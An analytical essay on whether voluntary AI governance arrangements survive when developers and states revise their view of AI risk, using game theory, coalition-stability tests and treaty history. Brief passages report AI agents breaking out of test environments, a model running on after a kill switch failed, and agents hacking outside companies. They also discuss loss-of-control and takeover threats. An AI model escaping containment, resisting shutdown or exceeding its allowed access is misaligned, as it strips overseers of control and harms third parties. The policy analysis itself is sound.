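# Whether cooperation on AI governance lasts when developers and states change their view of the risk

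## The arrangements and the beliefs behind them

Cooperation on AI governance means companies and governments working together to limit the dangers of advanced AI. They test models before release, warn one another of accidents and agree on standards. Under the more ambitious proposals, they would also avoid some kinds of development altogether. The main companies involved are the frontier developers, which train the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many states take part, but the United States and China matter most.

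An arrangement is any pledge, accord, dialogue, contract or treaty by which developers or states coordinate their conduct on AI risk. Few arrangements are legally binding. The Council of Europe adopted a binding convention on AI in 2024, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that many existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. A voluntary arrangement lasts as long as its members want to keep it, which depends in part on their changing beliefs about how dangerous AI is.

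### Who cooperates with whom

Some arrangements are between developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now use it to share information about outsiders who train imitation models on the output of American ones. This requires members to give up a little secrecy but does not require them to slow development. The same three firms also plan a standards body, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes as modelled on the American regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms.

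Other arrangements are between developers and a government. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the voluntary accord calls on them to monitor their frontier models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check that monitoring, and have a board committee oversee all of it.

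States also make arrangements with one another. In the same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The agreement provides for talks but doesn't limit what either government may build. Trump told reporters at the time that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

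States and companies can join the same arrangement. Six countries and ten companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November 2026, and the companies promised to permit some independent testing and to give early warnings. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the American and Chinese governments had not signed, nor had Google or Meta. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) regard such a patchwork as a strength, because the rest can survive if one part fails. They also concede that no broad consensus on military AI is possible until the United States and China agree.

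### Why rivals cooperate, and why they might stop

Rivals have a reason to cooperate because a disaster would hurt all of them, but they also have a reason to compete because only the leader gains from being ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models both incentives with two firms. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and each firm chooses how fast to develop its own technology. Once the leader's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. The firms care only about profit, so any restraint they show comes from self-interest.

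Racing means developing AI capabilities as fast as possible, whatever the state of safety work. Pacing means keeping the growth of capabilities to a speed that safety work can match. The term "pacing" entered public debate in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his call, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). But each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead, an obstacle that Fudenberg and Koh describe at the start of their paper. Such a firm fears defection, which means breaking an arrangement, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage over partners who keep it.

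The table expresses the fear as payoffs for A and B. The numbers come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them to set out the case for racing before arguing against it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

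| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by pacing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, yet both would do better if both kept silent. An equilibrium is a combination of choices that no player can improve on by changing only its own choice. The only equilibrium in this table is for both to race, so each party to an agreement to pace would gain by breaking it.

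Suppose a player who races alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because racing alone now looks dangerous to the racer as well. A should still race if B races, since 2 is more than 0, but should now pace if B paces, since 3 is more than 2. This game is called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits gets nothing. The game has two equilibria, one where both pace and one where both race, and both players prefer the first.

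The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt call for different arrangements. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement fails unless somebody punishes defection or rewards restraint. The forum essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that in a stag hunt, a treaty strictly needs no enforcement once each side is sure the other will comply, and that the hard part is becoming sure. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the term "trust dilemma" for much the same reason. Trust matters because mutual racing is still an equilibrium of the stag hunt, so even a partner that fully accepts the danger will race if it expects the other to.

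### What the partners fear

Four dangers recur in the writing on AI races, and they do not all push the payoffs in the same direction.

The first is misuse. Scholefield and her co-authors list fake content, cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such harm crosses borders, which is one reason they give for international agreements.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people who run them and, in the extreme case, that nobody can stop them. Experts disagree about how likely the extreme case is, but milder cases have already happened. Fladgate reported that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed by the end of September 2026 that AI agents had broken out of test environments. It also reported a separate incident in which a model kept running for more than two hours after an automated kill switch failed.

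Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state which expects a rival's AI to bring total military superiority has a motive to attack before the rival achieves it. They also worry that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being unable to destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. AI that could find submarines and missile launchers would make such a strike more likely to succeed, and faster military decisions would leave less time to correct a false alarm.

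The last danger is that the winner of the race could take control over everyone else. Writers on the subject call a lead large enough to allow this a decisive strategic advantage. Its holder might be a hostile state or a small group at home, and Katzke and Futerman count the undermining of liberal democracy among the risks of a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this advantage is as easy to gain as racers assume. A lead of one model generation may not be enough, and a rival who falls behind can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

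Loss of control would ruin the winner along with everyone else, so fear of it lowers the payoff of racing alone (the 4 in the table) and moves the game towards a stag hunt. The prospect of domination raises that 4 for anyone who hopes to win and lowers the 0 for anyone who fears being left behind. Two governments can therefore agree that advanced AI is extremely dangerous and still draw opposite conclusions, if one fears losing control of the systems and the other fears its rival winning.

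How much the fear of losing should matter depends on what mutual restraint is expected to achieve. In the forum essay's model, if both sides pause, nobody builds the dangerous system and nobody loses. Fear of coming second then makes misplaced trust more harmful, but it cannot turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, assumes instead that one of two countries will reach AGI in any case, so if both hold back, each still has an even chance of coming second. The worse second place looks, the stronger the temptation to accelerate, even against a careful rival. The RAND model seems closer to Amodei's proposal for pacing, which would slow development without ending it.

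### Beliefs inside the payoffs

The numbers in the table are estimates of what a lead would be worth, how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument shows that changing these estimates can change whether racing dominates, even when the world stays the same. They start with the table above, as a racer would fill it in. They then argue that the risks of a race are worse than racers admit, and cut the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1. Next they argue that a lead brings less than racers hope, and cut the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing no longer dominates.

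The third version falls on the border between the two games. Racing alone now has exactly the same payoff as mutual restraint, so racing is still never the worse choice, and it is the better one if the other side races. Near the border, a modest change of view is enough to change the game, since a slightly more pessimistic estimate would make it a stag hunt and a slightly more optimistic one would make it a prisoner's dilemma again. The paper warns against relying on the exact figures. It also sets aside the possibility that a disaster such as human extinction would be far worse than losing to a rival, which would favour restraint further.

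Abraham and colleagues find the same two cases in general terms. Two countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared loss from a disaster, and a game of the stag-hunt type if it does not. Their model assumes that both countries see the benefits and risks alike, which real partners seldom do. Real partners are also seldom equals, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds two further possibilities when one state is ahead. If both states think losing control would be bad enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. In an intermediate case, the leader pauses out of caution while the laggard, which is less worried and has a small chance of overtaking, keeps racing. Roussel and colleagues stress that these choices depend on how bad the states think losing control would be, regardless of how bad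 it would actually be.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of disaster restrains nobody, because the loss from a shared catastrophe enters every player's payoff identically and so cancels out of the decision, however large it is. In the RAND model, this holds only when the rival is already accelerating. Both countries suffer the full loss if either one accelerates, so a country whose rival is accelerating cannot avoid the loss and has only the gain from being first to consider. If the rival is holding back, the country brings on the loss only by accelerating itself, so the full loss counts in its decision. On these assumptions, fear can keep two cautious countries from accelerating, but it gives neither a reason to hold back once the other accelerates. Fudenberg and Koh get a more hopeful result. In their model, firms can observe and respond to each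 other's moves, and a high enough hazard rules out permanent racing.

An arrangement therefore depends on its partners' risk assumptions, which are their working beliefs about how likely AI harm is, when it would come, what would cause it and what would prevent it. Of these beliefs, the one that affects the table most directly is the perceived hazard, the chance of disaster that a partner believes unrestrained development would bring. An accident can raise it, and a new government can perceive a lower hazard than its predecessor did. A rival's new model can make a lead look more valuable without changing the perceived hazard. Any of these changes can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, or the reverse, even if the text of the agreement stays the same.

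Partners also need not share a view of the risk when they sign an agreement. Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Trump all signed the White House Accord of September 2026. That month, Amodei was calling for a slower pace, while Zuckerberg was arguing that developers already have strong incentives to move safely. Trump, in Fladgate's account, dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax" before the United Nations.

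Do such arrangements last when their members change their view of the risk? How do partners who can see much of the same evidence come to disagree about it? Which features of an arrangement, such as inspection, conditions agreed in advance or a lawful way to leave, help it last after its members stop holding the beliefs that led them to create it?

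## What it means for an arrangement to be stable

People call an arrangement stable when they expect it to last, but the word covers three different properties. A change in the partners' view of the risk does not affect all three in the same way.

An arrangement is self-enforcing if each partner prefers to keep it, given what the others will do, even without an outside enforcer. States depend on this property because no court can compel a great power to keep its word. An agreement to pace AI development is self-enforcing in a stag hunt between partners who trust each other, but not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

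An arrangement is robust if it would stay self-enforcing over a wide range of beliefs and circumstances, not just the current ones. Suppose two developers have a pact to limit the pace of development, and each will keep it as long as it thinks unrestrained development has at least a 10% chance of causing disaster. If both now put the chance at 11%, the pact is self-enforcing, but one reassuring test result could lower their estimates below 10% and end it. A pact that both would keep at any estimate above 1% is much more robust, though it too would stop being self-enforcing if their estimates fell to 0.5%.

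An arrangement is resilient if it recovers after a breach, a shock or a partner's exit. A robust pact may not be resilient. Suppose each partner threatens to answer any violation by never cooperating again, which game theorists call the grim strategy. The threat deters cheating even when the temptation is large, but one accident or false alarm ends the pact for good. Hostile neighbours who keep signing ceasefires and breaking them within weeks have an arrangement that is resilient but not robust. None of their ceasefires survives much temptation, but they always agree to another.

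Not all economists accept the grim pact as self-enforcing. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, also requires that the countries that must punish a violator prefer doing so to forgiving it and renegotiating. In his repeated game, the violator makes amends by cooperating for a time while the others do not, so a pact that meets this standard gives a violator a way to return to cooperation. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, doubt that the term "self-enforcing" adds much to older ideas of stability, and complain that game theory has no commonly accepted definition of it. Work on AI has begun to separate some of these questions. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements that rely on AI chips able to prove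 how their owners use them, and analyse recovery from disturbances separately from the conditions for stability.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, recovered from a serious breach. Chayes and Chayes (1993) recount in *On Compliance* that the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the treaty confined such radars to the edge of the country. The United States protested for years and tied the matter to future arms agreements, but it stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The treaty was more resilient to a breach than robust to a change in how a party saw the risk, since the United States withdrew in 2002 after its view of the missile threat changed.

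### Long life, compliance and effectiveness

None of the three properties is the same as long life, compliance or effectiveness, and an arrangement can have one of those without the others. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons under it until defectors exposed the programme. Members of the international whaling convention complied fully with its quotas, according to Chayes and Chayes, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

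Restraint can also continue after the inspections that verified it have stopped. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Wasil and colleagues report that both countries said they would keep to its numerical limits, but that without inspections each found it harder to confirm that the other was doing so.

Suppose ten developers pledge never to release a model that they themselves consider unacceptable. The pledge is self-enforcing because it requires nothing of them, and it would remain so whatever they came to believe about AI. It is therefore as robust as an arrangement can be, but it has no effect. Chander and Tulkens conclude that neither stability nor cooperation is desirable in itself, and this pledge is a good reason to agree with them.

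Two rivals with equal computing power might agree to limit the size of their models. Each keeps the agreement because it sees no better than an even chance of winning a race. The limits are real and both sides always observe them, so the pact is effective. But if one rival doubled its computing power, it would expect to win and would leave. The pact is therefore self-enforcing but not robust, and no amount of compliance while the rivals are equally strong would reveal this weakness.

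Suppose a standards body rewrites its testing rules every January, but no member ever leaves. Whether this counts as stable depends on whether the rules or the membership is supposed to last. Chander and Tulkens make a related point when they ask whether stability belongs to a coalition or to the outcome it produces. Chayes and Chayes regard changing rules as normal, since treaties that last must adapt to new technology and politics. But members might equally stay because each revision weakens the rules, in which case the body would slowly become an empty pledge.

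Finally, imagine that two developers agree to hold back models that can exploit a flaw in banking software until the banks have repaired it. Three months later the banks finish the repair, both developers release their models, and the pact ends. Ranked by duration, this pact comes last, below even the empty pledge, although it did everything its members wanted. Real cases are harder to judge, because one partner may believe the work is done while the other thinks the danger remains.

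### Shallow and deep cooperation

States seem to keep most of their treaties, and few treaties contain serious penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that this record may only show that states make promises that are easy to keep. It is therefore not a safe basis for concluding that AI agreements could do without penalties.

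Downs and colleagues start from the fact that states choose their treaties. Governments seldom spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect members to break, so existing treaties are a biased sample of possible treaties. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She finds no more mistakes at concerts in the district that cut rehearsals by 75%, but that district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

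A treaty's depth is the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits do, so a deeper treaty needs a threat of harsher punishment. In the paper's example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each country would answer cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

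If this is right, treaties with weak enforcement should be either shallow or frequently violated. Both camps agree that violations are infrequent, so the treaties should be shallow, and Downs and colleagues find many shallow treaties in arms control. The first American-Soviet agreement on offensive missiles froze the number of land-based launchers at roughly its existing level, and its successor allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. In trade, where commitments did become deeper, governments strengthened the means of punishing violations at the same time.

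The argument is weakest in how it measures depth, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty. The treaties at the end of the Cold War required large cuts in missiles and warheads but had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet Union's earlier conduct is a poor baseline, because the Soviet political system was disappearing. They may be right, but a sceptic could explain away almost any deep treaty this way.

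Their target was the "managerial school", which Chayes and Chayes had defended three years earlier. Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally comply, but they call this a working assumption that no statistics could prove, and they do not claim to have measured compliance. In their view deliberate cheating is rare, and most breaches come from ambiguous wording, from governments that lack the means to carry out their promises, or from the time that social and economic change takes. Their remedy is to clarify, assist and persuade. Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes the school as holding that formal enforcement provisions are almost irrelevant. This slightly overstates the position of Chayes and Chayes, who make an exception for egregious cases.

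Their best answer to the criticism that treaties are shallow is that a shallow treaty can become a deep one. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required its members only to cooperate on research and policy concerning the ozone layer. Two years later, as scientists came to agree about the harm done by chemicals called CFCs, the Montreal Protocol set a 50% cut in CFC consumption, and in 1990 the members agreed to end it. Downs and colleagues dispute the example, arguing that most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified the protocol.

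Both camps also cite oil tankers as evidence. Limits on how much oil ships could discharge at sea worked badly for more than two decades. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the discharged water, and nearly every owner complied. Chayes and Chayes stress that inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The rule probably needed both easy inspection and the threat of detention to work.

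For AI, the most important consequence of this definition is that an agreement's depth depends on what its parties believe. A developer that fears losing control of its next model might delay it with or without a pact, so a promise to delay is shallow for that developer. If the fear fades, the same promise becomes deep, and the developer's earlier compliance is poor evidence of what it will do next. Downs and colleagues accept that changes in ideas, technology, prices and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, and that such changes can also weaken it.

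### Who stays and who joins

Barrett finds it hard to take sides in this debate because the debate treats two problems as one. A state can sign a treaty and then break it, or it can decline to sign and still benefit from the restraint of those that did. A norm of keeping one's word helps only with the first problem, since no norm obliges a sovereign state to join. Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024) also lists participation and compliance as separate topics.

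Economists test whether participation is stable by asking whether any member would gain by leaving and whether any outsider would gain by joining. The test comes from a study of cartels, *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983). Members of a cartel produce less to raise the price. Outsiders sell at the same high price without limiting their output, so each outsider earns more than each member. A member may stay anyway, because leaving would lower the price, and it could lose more from the lower price than it gained by producing more.

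When a coalition has k members, each member gets M(k) and each outsider gets O(k). The coalition is internally stable if M(k) is at least O(k − 1), what a member would get after leaving. It is externally stable if O(k) is at least M(k + 1), what an outsider would get after joining. d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that a finite number of identical firms can always form a cartel that is stable in both senses. The cartel may be small, and in their worked example it has three members however large the industry is.

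Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, took a similar approach to treaties, which no third party can enforce, and found that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. The same reasoning applies to pacing. Suppose there are five developers, and each one that paces gives up benefits worth 5 but reduces the expected damage to every developer, itself included, by 2. The numbers are invented, but the payoffs have the simple linear form used in Barrett (1998).

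| Developers pacing | Payoff to each that paces | Payoff to each that races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | – |

If the members of a coalition choose whatever is best for them as a group, two members would not pace, because each would lose 5 by pacing and save the pair only 4. Three members would, because each one's pacing would save the group 6. A coalition of three is also stable. A member gets 1 and would get 0 if it left, because the other two would stop pacing. An outsider gets 6 and would get only 3 by joining.

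Now one member lowers its estimate of the damage, believing that each developer's restraint saves it 1.5 instead of 2. Membership now seems to it to be worth 3 × 1.5 − 5, or −0.5, which is worse than the 0 it expects if the pact collapses. It leaves, the other two stop pacing, and the coalition ends, even though the actual danger and the other members' views have not changed. A member leaves once its estimate falls below about 1.67, which is one-sixth less than 2.

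The collapse need not be final. The two remaining members each lose 1 when the pact ends, so they could pay the doubter to stay. Alternatively, one of the two outsiders could take its place, since each member of a new coalition of three would get 1 and everyone gets 0 without a coalition, though each outsider would prefer that the other join. If only three companies could build such models, there would be no replacement. The example also assumes that each additional developer's restraint helps equally. If a single racing developer can cause the whole disaster, restraint by three of the five achieves very little.

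Chander and Tulkens object to the test because it assumes that the remaining members merely adjust to an exit. Suppose all five developers pace and get 5 each. On the usual test, a member that leaves gets 8 because the other four carry on, so the coalition of five is unstable. Chander and Tulkens assume instead that the other four would break up and act separately. A member that left would then get 0, so all five stay. But the four would have to give up 3 each to carry out this threat. Barrett considers such threats not credible, while Chander and Tulkens defend them as farsighted.

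If Barrett is right, all the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains from it are small. In the example, if the cost of pacing rises from 5 to 9, four members would no longer find restraint worthwhile, because each one's restraint would save the four of them only 8 in total. Five members still would. All five therefore join and stay, but each gains only 1, whereas full cooperation at the lower cost would have given each of them 5. The larger coalition is also more fragile, because it would break if one member's estimate fell by just over a tenth.

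### Reasons for keeping an arrangement

Economic tests take the partners' payoffs as given. The philosopher John Rawls examined why people support an arrangement. He asked how people with incompatible religions and moral outlooks could sustain a just society over generations. He called a settlement a modus vivendi if each side keeps it only because it cannot do better under the current balance of power. He compared this to a treaty between two states, each ready to pursue its own aims at the other's expense if conditions change. His historical example was religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith, so either side would have ended toleration once it was strong enough.

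In an overlapping consensus, each side supports the arrangement for its own moral reasons. One government might restrain AI because it believes that nobody may gamble with other people's lives, and another because its religion forbids leaving certain decisions to machines. Neither has to accept the other's reason, and each would still have its own reason to support the arrangement if it became the stronger party.

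The pact between rivals with equal computing power is a modus vivendi. While they remain equal, the coalition test cannot distinguish it from an overlapping consensus, because in both cases every partner prefers to stay. The difference appears when one side gains more computing power. An economist could reply that moral reasons belong in the payoffs, since a partner that thinks defection is wrong gains less from defecting. That seems fair, and it turns Rawls's contrast into a claim about robustness, namely that the value partners place on an arrangement changes less with the balance of power when they value it for moral reasons than when they value it as a bargain.

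Rawls also thought that a modus vivendi could develop into a consensus as people came to value the arrangement itself. Chayes and Chayes similarly argue that states revise their idea of their own interests as they negotiate treaties. Both processes take time, but a single model can shift the balance of power in AI.

Moral support gives less protection against a change in the perceived risk. A government that refuses to risk other people's lives has a reason to restrain AI only while it believes that AI endangers them. If it decides the danger is negligible, it can leave the arrangement without giving up any of its principles.

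## Whether partners must share the same view of the risk

Two governments can both believe that advanced AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster and still want different rules, because the probability of harm is only one part of a risk assumption. The other parts are beliefs about when the harm would come, what would cause it, who would suffer, how much being first is worth, and what would show that a system is safe. The two imaginary governments in the table agree on the probability but differ on all of these other beliefs.

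| Part of the risk assumption | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disaster | 10% | 10% |
| Timing | Within two years | In about fifteen years |
| Cause | AI systems escape human control | Terrorists misuse AI systems |
| Who would suffer | Everyone | Mainly the country under attack |
| Value of being first | Small | A lasting military advantage |
| What would count as safe | Researchers understand how a system comes to have its goals | The system fails tests of weapons knowledge |

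Government A wants immediate limits on training. Government B would accept tests before release and tight security around finished models, but it sees no reason to slow its own laboratories. Slowing them would mean giving up a military advantage and, in its view, would do little to stop terrorists.

Governments that disagree about the risk can still agree on a limit. One that puts the danger at 2% and cares little about leading may accept the same limit as one that puts it at 20% and badly wants to lead. Each has to believe that the benefits of its restraint outweigh the drawbacks, and many combinations of the six beliefs lead to that conclusion.

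### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a short public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". As Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. They worried mainly about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control. A week earlier, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

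*Pacing the Frontier*, compiled by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), contains all 70 public comments copied from the statement's website on the day it appeared. The commenters disagree about almost every part of the risk. Leo Gao of OpenAI believes people must slow the race to survive. Nate Kratzer of Meta thinks good outcomes are most likely, but finds the chance of a catastrophe high enough to take seriously. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the current pace is dangerous yet, but thinks it could become so within a couple of years. An anonymous Meta employee considers the hacking skills of frontier models exaggerated, but worries that even moderately capable models could attack hospitals. Dylan Moore of OpenAI supports the tools but wants the United States to keep its edge.

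Danny Sawyer of Google expects deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and thinks a careless attempt could do more harm than good. He signed anyway because he would rather any attempt be planned than improvised in a crisis.

The commenters volunteered their views, so the comments cannot show how common each view was among signers. But people who disagree about the danger, and even about whether pacing would help, signed the same text.

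### Knowing what the others believe

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helps establish common knowledge that developers may need ways to coordinate. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This is a stronger condition than everyone believing the same thing, and the difference matters in a stag hunt.

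In the stag hunt described earlier, a developer that paces gets 3 if its partner paces and 0 if its partner races, while a developer that races gets 2 either way. If these numbers are amounts and not just rankings, pacing is the better choice only when the developer thinks its partner is more than two-thirds likely to pace. Suppose both developers fear losing control of AI, but each thinks the other is only 60% likely to share that fear. Both will race, even though they share the view of the risk that would have let them keep a pact.

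Suppose A and B each learn privately that the other is afraid, perhaps from an engineer who changed jobs. A knows that B is afraid but doesn't know whether B knows the same about A. B may still expect A to race, and so race itself, which may lead A to race too. A public declaration can remove these doubts on both sides, because each sees the other hear it. Jeff Klingner of Google hoped for something like this when he wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the companies all see that the others also want to slow down.

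The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the open letter. He also reproduces a count by which about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. A signature showed that the signer wanted tools to pace frontier AI development to exist, but not how much danger the signer would have to see before using them.

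Publicity can also weaken restraint. If a partner announces that it no longer believes in the danger, the others learn that the pact is less secure than they thought. A developer that was 70% confident in its partners might drop below two-thirds and start racing, even though its own view of the risk hasn't changed.

### The case for shared beliefs

According to one argument, restraint lasts only while every partner believes in the danger, because it requires sacrifices that a partner will make only if it holds that belief. On this view, if one partner stops believing, it leaves, and the others then leave too.

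The history of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty gives the argument some support. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) describes how scientists who opposed missile defences developed a new understanding of nuclear deterrence in the 1950s and 1960s and passed it on to American officials. They also kept up links with Soviet scientists, and these efforts helped lead to the treaty of 1972. The treaty ended after the United States changed its view of the missile threat. It seems that shared beliefs helped create the treaty and that losing them helped end it, but one treaty cannot show that every agreement works this way.

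How much partners give up depends on what they have promised. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit large training runs, possibly for decades. They accept that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Partners give up far less by warning a rival about an accident. Mowshowitz even thinks individual companies would gain by moving resources into safety work, because he expects this work to increase sales.

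Someone who doubts that AI systems will take over can still have reason to accept the burdens of a halt. Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly because they fear a takeover, but they point out that it would also reduce mass unemployment, misuse and instability between states. Somebody who cares only about jobs could therefore support the same rule.

Side payments can persuade a partner that sees no danger to cooperate. Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing economic sanctions if the offer fails. This approach works only while those making the offers still believe in the danger. A state might also exaggerate its doubts to get a better offer.

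Reputation can keep a partner cooperating for a while after its fears have faded. A company that breaks a public promise may lose the trust of regulators, customers and its own staff, which would make its next promise less credible. But reputation has this effect only if others notice the breach and still care about it. If everyone's fears fade together, few people will think badly of the first company to leave.

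Whether different reasons for restraint make an arrangement last longer depends on how many partners it can lose and still continue. Suppose two partners each have one reason for restraint, and any reason has a 20% chance of losing its force within five years. If they share a reason that would fade for both at once, there is an 80% chance that both stay and a 20% chance that both leave. If their reasons are different and unrelated, the chance that both stay falls to 64%, which is worse for an arrangement that needs both partners. But the chance that at least one stays rises to 96%, which is better for an arrangement that can continue after one leaves. If each partner has both reasons, and either would be enough to keep it in, even an arrangement that needs both partners has a 96% chance of lasting.

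Developers that stop believing in the risk cannot always stop cooperating, because domestic law binds them until somebody repeals it. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Governments can also hold models back directly. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that the government forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

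Law restrains a company better than it restrains the government that made it. A government that no longer fears AI can amend its laws or stop enforcing them, and a president can revoke an executive order without the legislature's approval. Domestic law therefore does more to delay a state from leaving cooperation than to prevent it. The delay may still be enough if the government's doubts about the risk are temporary, for example because a new government needs time to study the evidence.

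Whether other partners follow one that leaves depends on which one it is. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not make others stop, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A pause would therefore fail if either leading power left, but might change very little if a small state with no frontier developer did. Other arrangements depend less on any one member. For example, companies that warn one another about accidents still benefit if one drops out.

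A weaker conclusion holds despite these objections. Each essential partner needs some lasting reason for restraint, and the other partners must be confident that it has one, but partners can have different reasons.

### Agreement on a rule without agreement on its grounds

Lawyers have long experience of this kind of cooperation. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) calls it an incompletely theorized agreement, by which he mainly means an agreement on a practice among people who do not agree on the reasons for it. For example, people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species because they believe humans have duties to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because they hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Similarly, people can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, and agree that a particular driver broke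 it, without having any theory of criminal punishment.

Sunstein's best example is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. Its seven members could not agree on how to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, and they lacked the evidence to work out which sentences would deter crime. They instead based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had given in the past.

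Sunstein's idea differs from Rawls's overlapping consensus in the level at which people agree. Rawls was more interested in people who share abstract principles of justice but disagree about particular cases, while Sunstein is more interested in people who agree about a case but disagree about the principle. He thinks such agreements keep the peace because the losing side loses little: "They lose a decision, but not the world." The agreements can also change as people learn more, since nobody has committed to a complete theory. But he warns that a rule may be unjust or foolish even if everyone accepts it.

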